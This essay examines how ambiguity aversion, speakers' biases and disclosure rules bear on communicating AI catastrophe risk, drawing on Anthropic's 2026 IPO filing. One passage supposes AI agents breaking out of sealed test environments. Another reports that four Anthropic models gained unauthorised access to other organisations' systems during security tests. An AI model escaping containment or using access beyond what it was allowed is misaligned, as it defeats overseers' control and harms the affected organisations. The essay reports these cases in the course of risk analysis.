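The standard example of ambiguity aversion is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player doesn't know. Before someone draws a ball at random, the player chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black. She then makes a separate choice between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow. A winning bet pays $100.

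| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people bet on red rather than black, and then on black or yellow rather than red or yellow, choosing the bet with known odds both times.

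No set of probabilities fits both choices. If the player bets on red rather than black because she thinks red is more likely, then P(red) > P(black). If she prefers betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow" for the same reason, then P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality.

A yellow ball pays the same whichever bet she takes within each pair, so it seems that yellow should not affect her choice. The statistician Leonard Savage made this idea, the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms of rational choice that he published in 1954. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, answered that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's axioms in such cases. He called their behaviour "deliberate and orderly".

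### The worst-case rule

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, showed that a simple rule could produce such choices. The person keeps a set C of probabilities that she takes seriously, which makes her probability imprecise. She values an option *f* at

V(*f*) = the minimum, over every P in C, of E_P[u(*f*)]

where u(*f*) measures how good the option's results are for her and E_P is their average if the probabilities are P. In other words, she works out the expected result under each probability in the set, keeps the worst one, and picks the option whose worst expected result is best.

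In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If the player cares only about the money, then under the rule a bet on red is worth $33 and a bet on black is worth nothing, because there may be no black balls. A bet on red or yellow is worth $33, because there may be no yellow balls, and a bet on black or yellow is worth $67 whatever the mix. The rule therefore gives both common choices, which are red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow.

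Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from a list of axioms about preferences. Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two options must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. A player might think a bet on black and a bet on yellow equally bad, because the urn could contain no balls of the colour she picks. She can avoid that risk by letting a fair coin decide which of the two colours wins, which makes her chance exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Another axiom weakens Savage's principle. Her ranking of two options must stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure prize, but it may change when what is mixed in is uncertain.

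They proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if she were applying the worst-case rule to some set of probabilities. That set reflects both her attitude and her evidence, and it need not match the range of experts' figures. But a listener with no expertise may have little besides that range to rely on.

### Two people with the same threshold

Suppose credible estimates of the risk from a new AI system run from 1 to 15 per cent, and the best single estimate is 4 per cent. Maya and Tom both have an acceptance threshold of 5 per cent. Let a good outcome count as a gain of 1, a catastrophe as a loss of 19, and refusing as zero. At a risk of *p*, the expected result of accepting is (1 − *p*) − 19*p*, or 1 − 20*p*, which is zero when *p* is 5 per cent.

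Maya goes by the best estimate and Tom follows the worst-case rule.

| What they hear | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| "4 per cent" | +0.2, accepts | +0.2, accepts |
| "1 to 15 per cent, with a best estimate of 4" | +0.2, accepts | −2, refuses |

Maya and Tom want the same things and trust the speaker equally. They differ only in how they respond to unknown odds, and a speaker who says just "4 per cent" keeps that difference from affecting the outcome. It was Tom's decision whether to go by the best estimate or the worst credible one, but the speaker has made it for him, perhaps without realising it.

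If Tom were shrewder, he would suspect that experts disagree and guess the range of their estimates. He would accept if he guessed 3 to 4.5 per cent and refuse if he guessed 2 to 10 per cent. His choice would then depend on guessing a range that the speaker could have told him.

Tom's rule is extreme, but a much milder version gives the same result. Ellsberg proposed a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case. If Tom gives the worst case of 15 per cent a weight of *w* and the best estimate of 4 per cent the remaining weight, he acts as if the risk were 4 + 11*w* per cent. That exceeds his 5 per cent threshold once *w* is above 1/11, so he will refuse if he gives the worst case even a tenth of the weight.

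An obvious weakness of the strict rule is that the most alarming estimate in the set decides everything. If the range had stopped at 4.5 per cent, Tom would have accepted. If one more expert had said 60 per cent, the value Tom puts on accepting would have dropped from −2 to −11, even if every other expert thought that figure absurd. Someone has to judge which estimates are credible, and for Tom that judgement matters more than the best estimate.

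It is also unclear how many people resemble him. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested more than 500 participants for *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2017). They found the usual aversion to ambiguity when people had a moderate chance of winning money. When they introduced losses or lower probabilities, most participants were indifferent to ambiguity or preferred it. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments had pointed to aversion when losses are unlikely, which is the laboratory condition closest to a catastrophe. Participants in such experiments stand to lose only small sums, so neither result is strong evidence of how people would respond to a risk of extinction.

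People's attitudes to unknown odds vary, which strengthens the case for giving the range. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 3 per cent, and who tends to hope for the lowest credible figure, would refuse if told the risk was 4 per cent but might accept if told it was 1 to 15 per cent. A developer who doesn't know how listeners feel about unknown odds cannot tell which of them a single number will mislead, or in which direction.

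### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that Tom's attitude is an error. They accept that Ellsberg's choices look sensible when each is made once, in isolation, but they think the choices become hard to defend when people make a series of decisions and get new information between them. If they are right, a speaker who leaves out the range might claim to be protecting Tom from his error.

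Suppose Tom bets on black or yellow, which he knows has a 2/3 chance of winning. After the draw, someone offers to tell him for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, he wins. If it isn't, he may switch his bet from black to red. Once he knows the ball isn't yellow, his chance of winning is between 1/3 and 1 with red, and between 0 and 2/3 with black. Under the worst-case rule, he should switch. But planning to switch amounts to betting on red or yellow, which he turned down at the start and which has a worst-case chance of winning of only 1/3. If Tom foresees this, he will prefer not to be told whether the ball is yellow, and would pay up to $33 to avoid finding out.

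That is an awkward trait in someone whose consent depends on disclosure.

Their other main example concerns money already spent. Tom can pay $30 to make yellow a winning colour, and he will then learn whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, he must bet on red or black. Under the worst-case rule, his best plan is to pay and then bet on black, which is worth $67 − $30 = $37. If the price were $40, he would keep his money and bet on red, which is worth $33. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, he faces the same urn and the same prizes whether or not he paid. Yet if he sticks to his plan, he bets on black when he has paid and on red when he hasn't. His choice then depends on a cost he can no longer recover, which economics students are taught to ignore.

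Several economists replied. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the calculations but does not find them embarrassing. He points out that people with ordinary probabilities carry out their plans when the time comes, and can decide what to do next without considering how they got there. Doing both in full rules out some attitudes to ambiguity, so an ambiguity-averse person has to give something up. Siniscalchi thinks Tom still values the information he pays to avoid, but values being held to his plan more. He agrees that choices that leave a person worse off whatever happens are irrational. Otherwise, he holds, if someone has thought her preferences through and still has them, critics who object are only reporting their own preferences.

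Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, objects that many of the criticisms do not apply to newer models of ambiguity aversion. He also thinks the urn is too narrow a test, and that other situations better show why sensible people might be averse to ambiguity.

The reply most relevant to headline numbers criticises the alternative to ambiguity aversion, which is to act on a single probability. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask how probable it is that all cydophines are abordites. The listener does not know whether the words refer to enzymes, grammar or algebra. Savage's theory requires him to act on some probability, but any number will satisfy it. Even 50 per cent is arbitrary, because he would have to give the same answer for semi-cydophines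 and super-abordites, and the answers soon conflict. Gilboa and colleagues think it irrational to pick a figure and then behave as if one had grounds for it. They apply the point to a government deciding whether to attack a country suspected of building nuclear weapons. If experts disagree about the probability, and the best choice at 90 per cent differs from the best choice at 20 per cent, the government can hardly justify a war by saying that it had to assume some figure.

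They think there may be no perfectly rational choice in such a case, because a person sometimes cannot both be consistent and refuse to act on beliefs she cannot justify. They describe two common responses. One is to keep to the status quo unless there is good reason to leave it, which can be criticized for favoring whatever happens to exist. The other is to plan for the worst case, which violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

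Al-Najjar and Weinstein have shown that the worst-case rule harms those who follow it as a general policy, and Siniscalchi does not really deny this. But the harm depends on the order in which choices and information arrive, and it doesn't arise in the decision about the AI system. Suppose research would reveal which estimate between 1 and 15 per cent was right. Tom could wait for the result, accept if the figure was below 5 per cent and refuse if it was above. Waiting could never leave him worse off than refusing today, so he has no reason to avoid the research.

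### Bets that someone has a reason to offer

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people make Ellsberg's choices, and their explanation matters more for consent than their verdict. Outside laboratories, people who offer bets usually know something about the odds that the other person doesn't. The seller of a used car knows its faults, and a stranger who proposes a bet on a horse may have talked to the trainer. It makes sense to avoid unknown odds when the other side can see or change them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people form this habit in daily life and carry it into experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them.

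Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy as a sign that people who understand probability better also see when the habit doesn't apply. Of the participants who could correctly reduce a lottery over lotteries to a single probability, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity. Of those who could not, 95 per cent were averse to it. This striking correlation could have other causes. For example, people who dislike any complicated gamble might do badly on the lottery test and avoid the unknown urn for the same reason.

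If the explanation is right, ambiguity aversion is a mistake only when nobody can exploit the listener's ignorance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call it "perfectly rational" to avoid a gamble when whoever offers it may know more about the odds or be able to influence them. AI developers are in that position because they know more than the public about how their systems behave in testing, and their precautions affect the risk. So the best-known critics of ambiguity aversion give Tom a reason to be cautious with an interested party.

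The economist Richard Zeckhauser advises investors who cannot judge the odds to ask how much more the other side knows. If the other side knows just as little, the investor has less to fear from dealing with them. On the probability of extinction itself, a developer may be guessing almost as much as Tom is.

### Respecting an attitude that may be wrong

Even if Tom's caution is a mistake, the law of consent has long allowed people to make mistakes. The D.C. Circuit thought a patient was free to refuse treatment for whatever reason appealed to him. That doesn't oblige other people to share Tom's view or stop arguing with him.

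*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of rational choice. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. In the paper's model, an option passes the objective test only if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set. With a threshold of 5 per cent and a range of 1 to 15 per cent, neither accepting nor refusing passes, because accepting is better at 1 per cent and refusing is better at 15. Had the range been 1 to 4 per cent, Maya could have shown Tom that he ought to accept. As it is, his refusal passes only the subjective test, so the developer cannot prove him wrong.

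Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a similar standard. They count a decision as rational if the person who made it would not regret it after someone took her through an analysis that added no new facts. To apply that standard to Tom, somebody would have to give him the range, explain how the worst-case rule can lead people to pay to avoid information, and see whether he changed his mind. A speaker who withholds the range because Tom might misuse it never carries out this test, and also withholds the range from people who would have used it well.

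The case against deferring to Tom's caution is stronger when the decision is collective. A patient who refuses an operation out of misplaced caution mainly harms himself, but a majority of voters like Tom could deprive Maya of a technology she had good reason to want. That might justify giving Tom's caution less weight in the final decision or asking voters to explain their reasons, but it would not justify asking him to vote on the basis of a number chosen to keep him from becoming cautious.

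### When refusing is also a gamble

The example assumed that refusing was safe and that everyone knew the benefits. Either assumption may be false. If the size of the benefits is unknown, a listener who judges by the worst case will assume they are small, which makes him more likely to refuse. But if refusing leaves people exposed to another danger of unknown size, the same attitude can favour accepting.

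Gilboa and colleagues describe a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but may cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows either probability. Some babies will probably die whatever she decides. Following the worst-case rule doesn't necessarily mean leaving the vaccine out, since the virus may be the greater danger.

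The same can be true of AI. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that would be just as bad as the one it might cause. Estimates of that other risk run from 0.5 to 20 per cent, with a best estimate of 3 per cent. If people accept the AI, they face its risk of 1 to 15 per cent instead of the other risk.

| Choice | Best estimate of catastrophe | Highest credible estimate |
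|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI | 4% | 15% |
| Refuse it | 3% | 20% |

Leaving aside any other benefits, Maya now refuses because 3 per cent is less than 4, while Tom accepts because 15 per cent is less than 20. Ambiguity aversion is therefore not a general argument for refusing new technology. A disclosure that gave a range for the danger of AI but a single number, stated confidently, for the danger of doing without it would unfairly push Tom towards refusal.

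### Telling people a range

Even someone who agrees that listeners are entitled to the range may object that ranges confuse or frighten people. Officials often give them little prominence. The US National Academies reviewed how the Environmental Protection Agency had handled three decisions, on arsenic in drinking water, air pollution and methylmercury. The agency sometimes did many uncertainty analyses, but it often put them in appendices, and the ranges did not always appear in its summaries.

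People who are told that a number is uncertain notice the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source falls only slightly, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people in all, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words, and little when it was given as a numerical range. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* slightly overstates the results by reporting no loss of trust in the source at all, but it fairly adds that people ought to be less confident in an uncertain number.

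A larger experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic, with 10,519 people in several countries, gave much the same result (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*). A numerical range lowered trust in the statistic slightly or not at all, and did not affect trust in the source.

Older studies of health risks found a more mixed response. In *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, Johnson and Slovic (1995) report three studies, each with 180 to 272 participants, in Eugene, Oregon. Participants read invented news stories about environmental hazards, some with a single risk estimate and some with a range. Many were unfamiliar with the idea that scientists might be unsure of a risk, but they could recognise uncertainty when the story presented it simply. Some thought an agency that discussed its uncertainty seemed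 more honest, and some thought it seemed less competent. A developer who gives a range might face both reactions. Participants' general attitudes to risk seemed to affect their responses more than the range did. They also found a risk of one in a million less believable than one in a thousand, so people may doubt a developer who accurately reports a very small risk. Johnson and Slovic described these as initial findings that needed confirmation.

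The worry that ranges alarm people has more support. In a survey about environmental risks, Viscusi (1997), in *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, found that people lean towards the more alarming of two sources when the sources disagree. If one source says 1 per cent and the other 15, for example, giving them equal weight produces an estimate of 8 per cent. Viscusi's respondents gave the higher estimate much more than equal weight, whether it came from government or from industry. Viscusi, Magat and Huber, in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, found the same tendency and report that it was strongest when experts disagreed.

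Viscusi treats the extra weight people give the high estimate as irrational, because it doesn't fit the standard model of learning from evidence. But a person who follows Ellsberg's milder rule would give the same answers on purpose. A survey that records only the final choice can't distinguish respondents who misunderstood the two figures from those who understood them and prefer to be careful. A survey could help distinguish them by showing respondents the average, explaining it, and asking whether they want to change their answers.

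Most of these experiments also tested a different kind of uncertainty from that in a range for AI catastrophe. A range around a migration figure reflects the limits of counting, and the experts who produce it usually agree about its size, whereas the range from 1 to 15 per cent reflects disagreement among experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that, across the experiments it covered, margins of error and similar technical uncertainty tended to do no harm or to help, while open disagreement among experts more often had bad effects, such as lower trust. The reassuring results of van der Bles and colleagues may therefore not carry over to AI.

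The objection that ranges confuse people is fairly weak, at least when a speaker gives a simple range in numbers. The objection that ranges frighten people has some support, but a single figure can reassure Tom into accepting a risk he would otherwise have refused. Viscusi's result also shows how much a speaker can influence people by choosing which estimates to mention. A speaker can leave out the highest credible figure to encourage the public to accept a risk, or make sure they hear it to encourage them to refuse.

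## Why developers might understate or overstate the risk

AI developers have reasons both to understate and to overstate the risk, because the same statement reaches several audiences. When an executive says "25 per cent" on a stage in Washington, the company's lawyers, customers, recruits and future shareholders hear it too.

| Audience | Reason to state a low number | Reason to state a high number |
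|---|---|---|
| Courts | A high number suggests that the company knew of the danger | A clear warning makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding something |
| Investors | They fear lawsuits, bans and accidents | A dangerous technology sounds like a powerful one |
| Customers | They may avoid a product that sounds unsafe | They may prefer a supplier that seems careful |
| Legislators | Alarm can lead to restrictions | Restrictions may hurt smaller rivals more |
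| Recruits | Some will not work on anything so dangerous | Others will join to make it safer |

### Reasons to play the danger down

A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A chief executive's public estimate of 25 per cent could help the plaintiffs show that the company knew of the risk, so a cautious lawyer would advise him to give a low number or none.

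Investors are a newer audience for developers' statements about risk. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, selling 980 million at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes a company under pressure from shareholders to profit from a technology that its leaders call an existential threat. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the prospectus closely and accused Anthropic of "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

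A developer might fear alarming legislators and customers, for reasons Anthropic gives in its prospectus. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warns that a serious accident at any AI company could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". A high enough probability estimate could provoke the same responses before any accident. Anthropic also relies on a few large customers, and it warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to delay or drop purchases.

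Amodei rejects the charge. On the day of the listing, he promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The company's structure gives his claim some support. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore cannot use their votes to make the founders play down the risk. But the founders own shares too, and the company has committed to spend about $900 billion on computing, so they still need investors to think well of the company.

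### Reasons to play the danger up

*Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (State of AI, 2026) makes the opposite charge, that Anthropic had reason to overstate the risk. It calls talk of extinction "unusually cheap" for Anthropic before the company had to file a prospectus, because such talk set it apart as the laboratory that worried about safety. That reputation also helped with recruitment, and Coxon himself joined because of it. The Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News similarly calls AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point.

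Other critics think the warnings advertise the product. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and of paradise both make the technology sound more powerful than it is. An investor who hears that a system might overpower humanity may conclude that it can also handle routine work such as accounting.

The best-known accusation about regulation came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was spreading fear to capture its regulators. Costly rules could help Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors more. A safety audit costing $10 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million, but only about 0.03 per cent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Amodei replied to Sacks by citing the Californian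 safety law that Anthropic had supported, whose main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That is a good answer about one law, but it doesn't show what the company would want from others.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, offers a reason AI researchers might overstate the risk without meaning to. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Among safety researchers, the essay suggests, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a note that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave those aside because people in the debate they address use high estimates to justify restrictions. When a developer seeks consent to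 a risk, the reasons for underestimating it matter just as much.

### Sincere belief and statements against interest

Some sceptics suggested that Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply were staged ahead of the share sale. Coxon had already denied that his resignation was a marketing stunt. State of AI finds the theory implausible, because no bank selling shares in a $2 trillion company wants its client's head of alignment science telling the public there is no plan for controlling superintelligence.

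Developers accused of exaggerating the risk may simply mean what they say. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns before they had any product to advertise. Amodei said at the listing that the company discusses the risks because "we think they are avoidable", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). But sincere people can still be biased, because they may examine a belief less closely when their friends and employer share it.

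Defenders can also draw on the law of evidence. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements but admit some that went against the speaker's own interests, on the theory that reasonable people don't say such things unless they believe them. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer who says its product might kill everyone is more believable than a campaigner who says so.

How strongly a warning suggests that the speaker believes it depends on what the speaker gains or loses by giving it. Suppose an executive who believes the danger is serious would warn the public with probability 0.5. If warnings only reduce sales, an executive who does not believe it might warn with probability 0.05, so a warning would multiply a listener's odds that the speaker is sincere by ten. If warnings also attract staff and headlines, the insincere executive might warn with probability 0.4, and a warning would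 raise those odds by only a quarter.

Hubinger's statement fits the legal idea better than Amodei's. Amodei gave his 25 per cent more than a year before the listing, while Hubinger spoke about ten weeks before it. The listing would let employees sell shares and make many of them millionaires, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*, so Hubinger risked his colleagues' money and presumably his own. The shares sold for more than the $70 to $78 that the company had proposed, which suggests that the warnings did little damage, but Hubinger could not have known that in September. His willingness to take the risk, like Soares's decision to stop saving for retirement, is better evidence that he meant what he said than that he was right.

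### What a biased speaker's number can convey

When a speaker can make any statement freely and nobody can check it, a listener who knows the speaker is biased can't correct for the bias just by subtracting, say, ten points from a number she thinks is ten points too high. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982).

In a simple version of their model, a developer knows the true level of a risk, or at least has an honest estimate of it. That number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A voter hears his report and chooses a response, such as how strict the rules on AI should be, also from 0 to 1. She wants her response to equal that number, while he wants it to be 0.1 higher, perhaps because strict rules would burden his rivals. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted.

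A developer who believed the risk was 0.25 would say 0.35 if the voter took his numbers at face value. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would say 0.45. He would offset any larger correction in the same way, so she could not infer his exact estimate from the number he gave.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether the probability is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". If the listener hears "below", she places it between 0 and 0.3 and responds with the average, 0.15. If she hears "above", she responds with 0.65. A developer who believes the probability is 0.25 wants a response of 0.35, which is 0.20 away from 0.15 and 0.30 away from 0.65, so he truthfully says "below". One who believes it is 0.35 wants a response of 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he truthfully says "above". One who believes it is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses,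 so he has no preference between them.

The developer cannot credibly use three statements. Each interval must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4, for him to be indifferent at each boundary. With two intervals, the widths are 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1. With three, even if the lowest had no width, the others would need widths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven credible statements, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the voter would learn nothing from the developer.

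So when this developer says "25 per cent", the voter learns only that the risk is below 30 per cent, because he would have said something equivalent if he had believed it was 5 or 29 per cent. This is still useful, since it removes 63 per cent of her initial uncertainty, measured as the variance of the true risk. But someone who would accept a risk of at most 0.1 per cent, or even 5 per cent, needs a much more precise estimate.

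If the developer instead wants her response to be 0.1 lower, the boundary moves to 0.7 by symmetry. She can then infer from his "25 per cent" only that the risk is below 70 per cent, so she responds with 0.35. Two voters who suspect him of opposite biases can therefore hear the same number and draw conclusions 20 points apart.

If the voter knows the size of the developer's bias but thinks either direction equally likely, the developer can state the response he wants and she can adopt it. With a bias of 0.1, this works for any number between 0.1 and 0.9. If he says 0.25, the truth is either 0.15 or 0.35, and her best response is their average, which is the 0.25 he asked for. He therefore has no reason to exaggerate.

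| What the voter thinks the developer wants | What "25 per cent" tells her | Her response |
|---|---|---|
| A response equal to the truth | The truth is 25% | 25% |
| A response 10 points higher | The truth is below 30% | 15% |
| A response 10 points lower | The truth is below 70% | 35% |
| Either 10 points higher or 10 lower, equally likely | The truth is 15% or 35% | 25% |
| A response at least 25 points higher or lower, and she knows which | Nothing | 50% |

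Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász made a related point in "When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts" (2008): forcing advisers to reveal which way they lean can reduce how much they communicate. The result depends on an even balance between the two biases. If the voter thought a downward bias was more likely, she would adjust the adviser's number upwards, he would allow for her adjustment, and exact statements would lose their credibility again. Developers have reasons both to understate and to overstate the risk, but those reasons are unlikely to balance.

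The model understates how honest speakers are. It assumes a speaker who will say anything that serves him, but in experiments by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006), people told the truth more often than it predicts. It also overstates what listeners know, because it assumes they know the speaker's exact bias, and no member of the public knows that about Amodei or Musk. The listener in the model estimates the risk at 50 per cent after hearing an uninformative speaker because the model treats every level of risk as equally likely beforehand. A voter who started at 1 per cent would stay at 1 per cent.

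### What listeners can infer from silence

Listeners do better when they can check the facts. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie will often reveal everything.

Suppose developers test how often their AI agents break out of a sealed test environment. Each developer's rate is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, and inspectors would catch any developer that published a false one. If nobody published, customers would assume the average, 20 per cent. Developers with rates of 0 and 10 per cent would publish to show they were better than that. The average among the rest would then be 30 per cent, so developers at 20 per cent would publish too. That would raise the average among those left to 35 per cent, so developers at 30 per cent would also publish. Customers could then conclude that any developer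 that hadn't published had a rate of 40 per cent.

This reasoning holds only if customers know the developer has run the test, publishing is easy, and silence has no innocent explanation. In practice, it often has one. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that when a columnist asked Anthropic about its prospectus, the company declined to comment, citing the rules that restrict what companies say during a share sale.

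Even so, the argument applies fairly well to accidents and test results. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). If another developer ran similar tests and published nothing, its customers would have reason to be suspicious. Amodei has championed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, which would let outsiders check more facts.

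A private degree of belief differs from a test result because nobody can verify it. If Altman announced that his p(doom) was 2 per cent, no inspector could show that it was really 20. An executive with a low number therefore can't distinguish himself from one who only claims to have one, so the process that forces developers with good test results to publish them never begins. Altman's failure to give a probability is no evidence that he has an alarming one, and he may not have one at all.

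### Why a forecasting record does not help much

Scoring forecasts penalizes speakers who regularly exaggerate, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that exaggerating rare dangers barely lowers a forecaster's score. A good record may therefore not show that a speaker avoids exaggerating those dangers.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, each predicting a different set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that he never goes below 1 per cent. If an event has a true probability of one in a million, G says one in a hundred, which is too high by a factor of 10,000. F is the better forecaster, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each of them to be 95 per cent sure that F's record would look better under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to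 whatever happened. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result.

Telling F and G apart takes so many forecasts because they differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events their average logarithmic scores differ by roughly 0.01, so the gap over all events is about 0.0001. Each forecast's score has a variance of about 0.1, so chance typically moves the average of *N* scores by √(0.1 ÷ *N*). With 10,000 forecasts that is about 0.003, or 30 times the gap. With a hundred million it is about 0.00003, which is small enough to reveal the gap. On the Brier score the gap is only about one millionth, so detecting it takes a trillion forecasts.

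Forecasters can fairly reply to the arithmetic that most of the luck comes from having F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, the luck would largely cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would separate them on the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. A long tournament could collect that many, so exaggeration of rare events is detectable in principle.

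The harder problem is that those thousand rare events would be things like bank failures and dam collapses. A forecaster who had judged them well would have earned some trust about rare events in general, but it is unclear how much of that trust would apply to predicting whether a technology nobody has built will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the Metaculus product manager that people can be skilled at forecasting AI progress, but not that this skill extends to forecasting extinction.

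Scoring rules can also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an uncertain forecaster does best to report the higher end of his range. This is only partly a distortion. Suppose he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent. He gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1.1 per cent. That is about eleven times the figure he thinks most likely, but it is also the right number for someone deciding whether to accept the risk.

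None of this disciplines a developer who names a figure in an interview, because nobody is scoring him.

### Speaking with and without legal liability

Legal liability can give speakers a reason to be accurate. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors who signed it and the banks that sold the shares. Amodei took on no comparable legal risk by answering a question on stage, nor did Hubinger by posting on X.

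A draft of Anthropic's prospectus included a warning about existential risk from AI in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported it alongside Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent. The company filed the document publicly on 26 October. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the passage begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and goes on to say that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" unless people develop and operate it with appropriate safeguards.

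That sentence contains no probability and doesn't quite state that the company shares the concerns. Zvi complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and "only in the passive voice". Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the warning alongside Amodei's own p(doom), which she gives as between 10 and 25 per cent.

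A percentage anywhere in the filing would have been headline news, but Mills, Boston 25 News and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* all describe the risk section at length without mentioning one. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November and again on 10 November, and the changes the press reported concerned the listing and the money. The first amendment proposed a Nasdaq listing without setting a price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026), and the second gave a price range and the number of shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*.

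WPXI reports that OpenAI postponed its offering until 2027, so it has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had offered both companies' lawyers a spoof draft in which a "Calamity Calibration Committee" continues to assess the likelihood of the end of the world but gives no figure.

The omission of a percentage is weak evidence of concealment. American rules require companies to describe their main risks but not to give probabilities for them, and few companies do. A percentage would also have been an opinion, which the courts treat differently from a statement of fact. Anthropic's lawyers had reason to leave the figure out whether Amodei's real estimate was 25 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

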